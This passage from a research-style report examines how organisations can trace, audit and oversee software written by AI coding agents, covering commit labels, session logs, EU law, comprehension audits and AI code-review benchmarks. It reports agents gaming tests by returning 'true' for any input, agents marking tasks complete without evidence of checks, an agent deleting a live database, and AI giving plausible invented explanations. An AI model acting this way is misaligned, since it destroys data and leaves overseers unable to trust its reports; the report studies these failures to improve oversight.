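Git AI used to link each line of code to a whole session, which could cover 10,000 lines across dozens of files. It now links each line to the message, reasoning and edit that produced it.

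Tracing a rule to its origin is harder when an agent regenerates the program. If people edit a program, an investigator may be able to trace an old line to the conversation in which someone first chose the rule. When an agent rewrites the whole dashboard, every line is new, so the investigator can trace the October code only to the October conversation and has to repeat the search for each of the four versions.

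### Why this rule, and who judged it right

Suppose the investigator finds all four conversations. The agent never mentioned that it was choosing between two dates, either in January or when it switched in July. After the switch, the share of late orders jumped, so in October the manager asked the agent to rebuild the dashboard and make the trend consistent with earlier months. The agent went back to using the revised date.

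This shows far more than the build record could, including what caused each change. But it doesn't explain why the revised date is the right one for a report that helps decide whether customers get compensation. The October version matches the January version, and nobody ever gave a reason for the choice made in January.

*TraceCoder* (2026) proposes a database that permanently links each change in generated code to the failed test that prompted it. In a payment system, the database could record why a safeguard like the one in Treude's example was added. It would have no record explaining the dashboard's date rule, because the tests used the same date as the code and never failed.

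The investigator also wants to know who decided the figure was right. The commit lists the manager as co-author, the build has the server's signature, and a colleague may have recorded an approval. These records show who started the work and who let it through, but not whether anyone compared the definition of "late" with the contract.

Some industries require a named author and a named verifier. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes development under NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities. The person directing the agent counts as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote, and the standard requires someone else to verify the work. An investigator would know whom to ask, but the verifier would have to remember what they checked or have a record of it.

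### How complete the records are

A real investigator would probably have much less. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an unusual case where the true authorship is known, because language models generated all the code for a computer-checked mathematical proof. Yet only 788 of the 2,778 commits (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. Early in the project, agents ran on developers' own computers and committed under the accounts already set up there, without adding a label.

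Users can also remove labels. Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text and Cursor lets them turn its label off. The default setting for naming Copilot as co-author in one popular editor changed in three consecutive releases. A rise or fall in labelled commits may therefore reflect a new setting rather than a change in how people work.

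Merging may remove even an intact label, because some projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one and rewrite the message. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) can count only labels that reach the final history, and it treats them as declarations that an agent took part, not as verified authorship.

Missing labels are hard to recover from the code. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the labels, and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. On projects it had not seen, at most 33% of the commits the best detector flagged had been labelled as an agent's. Some of the others may have been unlabelled agent work, so the share written by agents may be higher. The detector relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, which a user can easily alter.

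In one case, the owner of a media player project rejected an unlabelled pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only helped to complete lines, and nothing in the records could show who was right.

Labels can also overstate an agent's role. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that a large dataset attributed to agents because of a branch name, an agent's account or a co-author line.

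| Who made the substantive code changes | Share of 325 pull requests |
|---|---|
| The agent alone | 67.1% |
| The agent and a person | 21.8% |
| A person alone | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 4.9% |

Two people agreed closely when they independently classified 100 of these, so the categories seem reliable. But they had to judge from the project's history, so they could have counted an agent's work as human if it committed code under a person's name, as happened in the proof project. The dataset also had errors, since 5.0% of the pull requests it listed as human contained an agent's identifier.

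These errors may partly cancel out in a count of agents' work across thousands of projects. They matter more to someone investigating a single wrong figure. If a person changed the date rule by hand in a pull request labelled as an agent's, that person may know why, but an investigator who relies on the label has no reason to look for them.

Agents that run repeatedly without a new request from a person are harder to trace. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) searched 36,487 open-source repositories for agents that start on a schedule or after an event such as a new pull request, and confirmed such loops in 217. Practitioners advise saving each loop's progress and findings in a "state file", but the researchers found no such file in the main version of any project's code.

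Most of these loops responded to individual events, usually by reviewing a pull request, so some probably had little to record. Others may have kept their notes elsewhere. When an AI examined 256 repositories more broadly, it reported some form of saved state in 35. But whoever inherits such a project may not find those notes with the code. The count of 217 also misses loops that developers schedule on their own computers, which leave no trace in the repository.

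Records of activity can also mislead. One project's history showed 6,290 runs of a workflow in which Google's Gemini was supposed to sort incoming problem reports. In every run that Lulla and colleagues checked, the workflow finished without starting Gemini.

Session logs are the most useful record for the investigator, and perhaps the easiest to lose. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude in response to 678 instructions. Some of the transcripts were gone because the tool deletes them after 30 days by default. With that setting, an investigator in October would find no transcripts from January, April or July.

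The surviving transcripts show that on 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code, it introduced an error into the code or the tests and fixed it before committing. The code history contains only the corrected versions.

A company may have good reasons to delete logs. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) reports text that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 agent sessions. Keeping every log for years would also preserve any such secrets, and sharing a log with an investigator could expose them.

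Khan and K S also checked how reliable the agents' progress notes were. Of the tasks that agents marked as complete after editing code, an estimated 57.8% had no evidence of a check in between. The sample is small, but an investigator who finds "dates verified" in a log should look for a test or query that verified them.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets the broadest new duties for software makers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

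Most of the Act's record-keeping duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will need a bill of materials that covers at least the components their product uses directly, though they don't have to publish it. They must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on sale or for as long as they support it, whichever is longer. The Act doesn't require them to record which lines AI wrote or to save the prompts.

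The Act covers products supplied to others in the course of business, whether or not they pay, so it does not cover a tool that a firm builds and uses only for itself. The late-orders dashboard therefore needs no bill of materials under the Act. If the company turned it into an app that its carriers could install, the Act would probably apply. This limit makes sense for a product safety law, but it excludes most of the disposable tools in this report.

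Other EU laws cover some internal tools because of what the tools do. If the dashboard handles customers' names and addresses, the General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the company to record the purpose of that processing, the kinds of data and who receives them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires banks and insurers to document the software that supports their business functions. Either duty might lead a company to discover a forgotten dashboard, but neither would require it to record why the query uses one delivery date and not the other.

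The EU's AI Act also has logging rules for high-risk AI systems, but an ordinary dashboard doesn't become one just because an AI wrote its code.

### Asking an AI to explain the code later

A company may not need people to remember any of this if an AI can read the saved records and explain the code when somebody asks. The records are too long for a person to read in full. A session can easily be tens of megabytes, according to Cunniffe's *Shipping Message-level Attribution*. Git AI addresses this with a command that retrieves the message behind a particular line, so that an AI doesn't have to summarise a 90-message conversation. Cunniffe is promoting a product but still admits that finding useful intent in saved sessions is "very hard".

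Leith's study suggests how accurate such explanations might be. Two AI models compared Claude's statements with the code, test results and later events. A person checked 400 of their verdicts and agreed with nearly all. Claude was right in 94.3% of its statements of simple fact, 91.1% of its explanations of how existing code worked, and 89.3% of its diagnoses of a problem's cause.

Those rates would make an AI a helpful guide to an unfamiliar program, and many employees would probably do worse on code they hadn't written. But an answer usually contains several statements, so between a fifth and a quarter of the responses had at least one error. The study also covers only one project with one user, and Claude was describing work in progress. If an investigator asked in October about January's version, the AI would have less to consult, although a newer model might use it better.

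The errors were plausible. When the user couldn't find a file, Claude said it was in the agent's separate workspace, then looked there and got the same error message. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed without a warning. In another case, Claude correctly identified which nine fields had changed in the program's output but attributed the changes to the wrong part of the program. Someone who checked only the nine fields would have believed the whole explanation.

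Summaries of the logs can have the same problem. In the nuclear software project, AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured" how the agent made its decisions. The developers suggest instructing the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts. This should help if the agent recognises a decision as important, but the dashboard's agent never treated the choice of date as an important decision.

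An AI is most likely to invent an explanation when the log is missing. If an investigator asks why the dashboard uses the revised date, an AI with only the code might reply that this date reflects the carrier's latest commitment and so measures the carrier's performance more fairly. Nobody had that reason in mind in January, so the investigator would be wrong to tell the customer that the company chose the date on those grounds, even if the reason is sensible and the purchasing department agrees with it.

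The investigator can guard against this by asking the AI for the exact message that contains the reason, then reading it in the original log. If the AI can't produce such a message, it is inferring a reason from the code. This check takes a few minutes, but it is impossible if the log was deleted after 30 days.

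## Ways to keep people able to explain the software they run

The investigator has to reconstruct the reason for the 5% figure because nobody could have explained it even when the dashboard went live. A company can prevent this by checking early that someone understands each tool, or it can limit the damage by restricting what an unexplained tool can do. Some companies reject the goal of keeping people able to explain software and judge it only by how it behaves. Practitioners recommend many such measures, but researchers have tested few of them.

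### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose the strictest check, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors pick a piece of finished work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. They designed the audit for leading AI companies, where the work might be a change to how a model is trained, but much of the procedure would suit other software.

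The auditors choose some work at random and some because it is important or shows signs of little human attention. They study the code, design documents and records of decisions without telling the team. Then they call a meeting at short notice, so people have little time to learn what they should already know.

In the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, team members explain what the software does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. No one has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer each important question. For the dashboard, an auditor might ask which date makes an order late and who chose it.

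The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. It passes with conditions if a gap is in a less important part or was left by a departed colleague, and it gets a deadline for closing the gap. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The team must then pause the work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release software. Individuals face no discipline, which gives them less reason to bluff.

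An audit tests whether people understand their software, not whether the software is good. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because its members can explain what they put off. The logistics manager could pass by explaining why the dashboard uses the carrier's revised date, even if that is the wrong date for the customer's contract. But explaining the choice would give someone who knew the contract a chance to object.

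Nobody has used these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time. They accept that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to find the problems. The best support so far is indirect. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

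### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share p of the work would fail, a randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, all n audits pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, auditing 17 pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. Finding rarer failures with the same probability takes many more audits.

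| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

A run of passed audits can rule out a widespread problem but not a limited one. If 5% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would still all pass 42% of the time.

The formula assumes that auditors choose each piece at random from the whole company. Suppose a company has four equally productive teams, and one of them can't explain any of its work. Seventeen audits spread at random across the company would almost certainly expose that team. But if the auditors picked one team at random and did all 17 audits there, they would have only a 25% chance of finding it. They might be tempted to do this because learning how a new team works takes time.

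The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of them, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 15%, and they would need 29 audits instead of 17. In a small company, the formula overestimates how many audits are needed. If there are only 40 pieces of work and ten would fail, 13 audits are enough.

Auditors may also miss disposable tools that are gone before the audit. In the earlier model of accumulating tools, 58% of the unreviewed tools in use after a year were forgotten ones, so auditors who sampled from running tools would mostly find those. This would help with cleanup, but it would miss, for example, a tool that emailed 400 customers the wrong delivery date and was then deleted. To include such tools, the company would have to keep their code and their makers' names until the auditors had drawn their sample.

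Spending 45 hours on a tool that someone made in ten minutes would rarely make sense. A colleague could instead ask the maker to explain one number from the tool, which might take five minutes.

### Checks before a change goes live

Several practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review would require at least one person to understand each AI-written change before release. One suggestion is for the coding agent to quiz the developer and block the change until the developer can explain it. The review reports no trial of such a quiz. The closest evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which two people who chose to question the AI about its code had high quiz scores. The agent may also fail to ask about something it overlooked, such as the choice between two delivery dates.

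Another common suggestion is to write down, before merging a change, what it is for, why the developer chose this approach and which unusual cases it might handle badly. This could prevent intent debt. In Newman and colleagues' survey of reviewers, 26% said that more context about a change's purpose or design decisions was one of the two most helpful measures they had used or seen.

But the same survey suggests that a good description is weak evidence that the author understands the change. Among reviewers, 47% said that descriptions now lacked necessary context less often, and 20% said more often. Yet about half said that authors were more often unable to explain their changes. The likely reason for this mismatch is that AI now writes many of the descriptions. So a reviewer who wants to know what an author understands should ask in conversation.

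Some developers also keep changes small, and one never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Size does seem to matter, at least for AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI reviewer's odds of catching a bug were about 41% lower when a change was one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale. This is a correlation, since nobody split the same changes into smaller parts to see whether reviewers caught more bugs. Splitting a large change also doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read.

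Newman and colleagues' respondents most often said it was helpful for authors to review their own work before asking for a colleague's time (27%). Only 11% chose a limit on size. The respondents were reviewers, who benefit when authors do more of the checking, and the researchers point out that these opinions don't show which measures work.

A company can't apply all these checks to every tool, so it has to decide where understanding matters most. It could sensibly start with Kanat-Alexander's factors, such as how much harm a failure would do and how many people depend on the program. A source used by Tavantzis and colleagues lists logins, payments, data deletion and database migrations as areas that especially need a human owner.

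### Limits on tools that are already running

Restricting a tool's access to data limits the harm it can do when nobody understands it, though it doesn't help anyone understand it. Kanat-Alexander suggests doing this, and Replit did it after its agent deleted a live database. No trial has measured how many incidents such limits prevent in small AI-built tools, but how they work is well understood, and the database enforces them whether or not anyone has read the code.

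A register of tools lets people look up whom to ask about each one. Each entry could list the tool's owner, its purpose, the data it reads and who uses its results. An entry takes a few minutes to fill in, but people who don't ask for approval may not register their tools either. Entries also go out of date. The manager might list the Thursday meeting as the dashboard's only use and never learn that purchasing had started copying its figures.

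Automatic expiry switches off tools that people forget to delete. In the earlier model, people forgot to delete eight tools a week. If the company switched off every tool after four weeks unless someone renewed it, at most 32 forgotten tools would be running at any time, and the total number of unreviewed tools would fall from 720 to 336.

That calculation assumes nobody renews a tool without thinking. The manager probably would renew the dashboard, since a colleague relies on it. Expiry must also cancel a tool's passwords and database accounts, and it can't undo the tool's lasting effects. There appear to be no published trials of registers or expiry dates for AI-built tools, although a company could easily run one by introducing them in some departments before others.

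### Rebuilding lost understanding

If people already can't explain a program, the usual advice is to return to older practices. Tavantzis and colleagues' sources recommend group walkthroughs, rotating responsibility for each part of the system, and having two developers retype and discuss difficult generated code. One source suggests a quarterly check in which the team lists AI-written files that change often and tests whether two engineers can explain each one.

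These methods are plausible because they make people work through the code, as the student in Parnas's anecdote did. But Tavantzis and colleagues didn't find evidence that any of them reduces cognitive debt. They also advise against using scores from such tests to judge individuals, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

If a team finds that nobody chose the dashboard's delivery date, it has to make the decision now and write it down.

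### How much automated review catches

Companies increasingly rely on AI reviewers as coworkers comment on a smaller share of changes. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many bugs AI reviewers find. They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the rest only afterwards.

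Each AI reviewer could explore the project as it stood at the time but did not know there was a bug to find. A reviewer succeeded if one of its five highest-ranked comments identified the bug.

| AI model | Caught of bugs people found before merging | Caught of bugs people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

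Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs overall, and each change took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%. More impressively, it caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed.

Yang and colleagues also report that people and AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. That figure is the half that people had already caught plus 64.2% of the other half, so it doesn't show how well people would review with an AI's help. In a controlled experiment they cite, AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

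The AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes from two large private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other code, the business or how the program behaves when it runs.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates, with the best systems catching only about a third of known bugs. The two studies conflict less than these rates suggest, because Pereira and colleagues tested older models and took all their bugs from reports of problems in merged code. GPT-5 mini caught about 33% of such bugs in both studies, so newer models would probably do much better on CR-Bench-v2 too.

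They found that Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, caught 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments sounded would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

Both benchmarks include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so they can't measure performance on a mistake like the dashboard's, where the request, the code and the tests all seem consistent. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions or comments, so a confident explanation from the dashboard's agent might make the mistake harder for an AI reviewer to catch.

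Neither benchmark tested what people knew about the code after a review. People can use these tools to learn, and 79% of the developers Newman and colleagues asked used AI to understand a change and guide their own review. But one developer hesitated to let an AI reviewer run unattended, because reviewing was the main way to find out what was happening in the product. Developers had found helpful ways to deal with inaccurate or long-winded AI comments, but not with their own overreliance on them.

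### The case for not reading code

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to other systems, set up a team with the opposite aim. Its two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, argues that since late 2024, agents left to work for a long time have tended to improve a program instead of accumulating errors.

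If that is right, people can help most by reliably telling the agents when the software is wrong. Reading code is a slow and indirect way to find out. It may be better to run the software in thousands of realistic situations and see what happens, since no reviewer could work through that many in their head.

The team's first attempt failed because agents passed narrow tests by writing code that returned "true" whatever the input. The team then wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user is trying to do, and often kept them outside the code, where the agents couldn't tailor their work to them. An AI judges the results, and the team measures the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

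The team also had agents build working copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services.

This approach could catch problems that someone reading the code would miss. Suppose someone tested the payment service against a copy of the provider that accepts a charge but never confirms it. The customer would be charged twice, and the team would see that the safeguard was missing without reading the code. The test only works if the copy includes that behaviour. According to Willison, who visited the team, agents built the copies mainly from the services' public documentation, so the copies may lack faults that the documentation doesn't mention.

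The method's main assumption, in StrongDM's own description, is that people have "fully specified" the work before agents take over. The logistics manager didn't know that "late" needed specifying. A scenario in which an order arrives after the promised date would have exposed the problem, but only someone who had thought about the two dates would have written it.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Hiding the test scenarios from the coding agents stops them from gaming the test but doesn't make the judge more independent. The objection is strongest when AI also writes the scenarios, because a person writing them would supply a definition of success that the agents didn't choose. The article also warns that when software built this way fails, nobody may know why or how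 to repair it, and that customers have no standard for judging whether a satisfaction score is good enough.

McCarthy's post doesn't report how many defects reached customers, so it doesn't show how well the team's method works. The method is also expensive. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use. Willison calculates this as $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

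A more detailed account suggests that it can cost less. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of its authors, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks building a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. Agents wrote about 420,000 lines of product code, and the professor read almost none of it. The project cost about $60,000, mostly the professor's salary, with $2,000 for Claude subscriptions.

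The professor relied on 1.16 million lines of tests, automatic checks, documentation and tools, 2.75 times as many lines as the product itself. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, the professor changed the design so that they couldn't make it, or added a check to catch it. For example, other agents at first checked whether the parts of the system stayed within their boundaries. As the code grew, this became expensive and gave inconsistent results, so the professor had the boundaries written down in a form that ordinary programs could check.

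The project is good evidence that one expert can build a large working system without reading its code. It doesn't show that the code was as reliable as reviewed code, because there was no comparison project. The method also responds only to visible failures. Some users found that their documents had passed accessibility checkers but lost part of their meaning.

The professor still understood the system. Someone who decides how its parts fit together and what every version must satisfy can explain a great deal about it, and might pass much of a comprehension audit. So not reading code doesn't always create oversight debt. Leaving code unread works best when people can say in advance what correct behaviour is, failures are easy to see, and someone with enough expertise has the authority to change the design. A manager with a one-off dashboard usually lacks this expertise and has little reason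 to build the tests.

### Comparing the measures

The table compares the measures for the three situations that create oversight debt. Where no source gives a cost, the entry is a rough estimate.

| Measure | Main cost | Known tool, unread code | Approved but not understood | Tool unknown to those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | About 45 auditor hours each | Tests understanding | Tests understanding | No help |
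| One person explains each change | Minutes to hours | Builds understanding | Exposes the gap | No help |
| Written explanation | Minutes | Helps if a person writes it | Helps if a person writes it | No help |
| Smaller changes | More changes to handle | Makes reading easier | Makes reading easier | No help |
| AI review | About $3 per change | Finds many bugs | Finds many bugs | No help |
| Hidden scenarios | $1,000 or more per engineer per day at StrongDM | Checks behaviour | Checks behaviour | No help |
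| Limited data access | Some setup | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm if the database enforces it |
| Register with owners | Minutes per tool | Shows whom to ask | Shows whom to ask | Helps if people use it |
| Automatic expiry | Setup and renewals | Limits how long it runs | Limits how long it runs | Works if the hosting platform enforces it |

Most of these measures don't work for a tool that nobody responsible knows about. To find one, a company has to control something the tool needs, such as access to the database. The database team could issue a separate read-only password for each tool, record the owner's name and have the password expire after 30 days. Every tool that used the database would then be in the register, provided the team also blocked automated logins with personal passwords, such as the manager's password that the dashboard uses.

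When the owner asks for a renewal, the team could require a quick check of the results. Of last quarter's 1,000 orders, 70 were late by the date first promised but not by the carrier's revised date. If the manager picked 20 orders at random and compared the dashboard's label for each with the promised date, there would be about a 77% chance (1 − 0.93^20) of including at least one of those 70. The check would take perhaps half an hour and wouldn't require reading any code.
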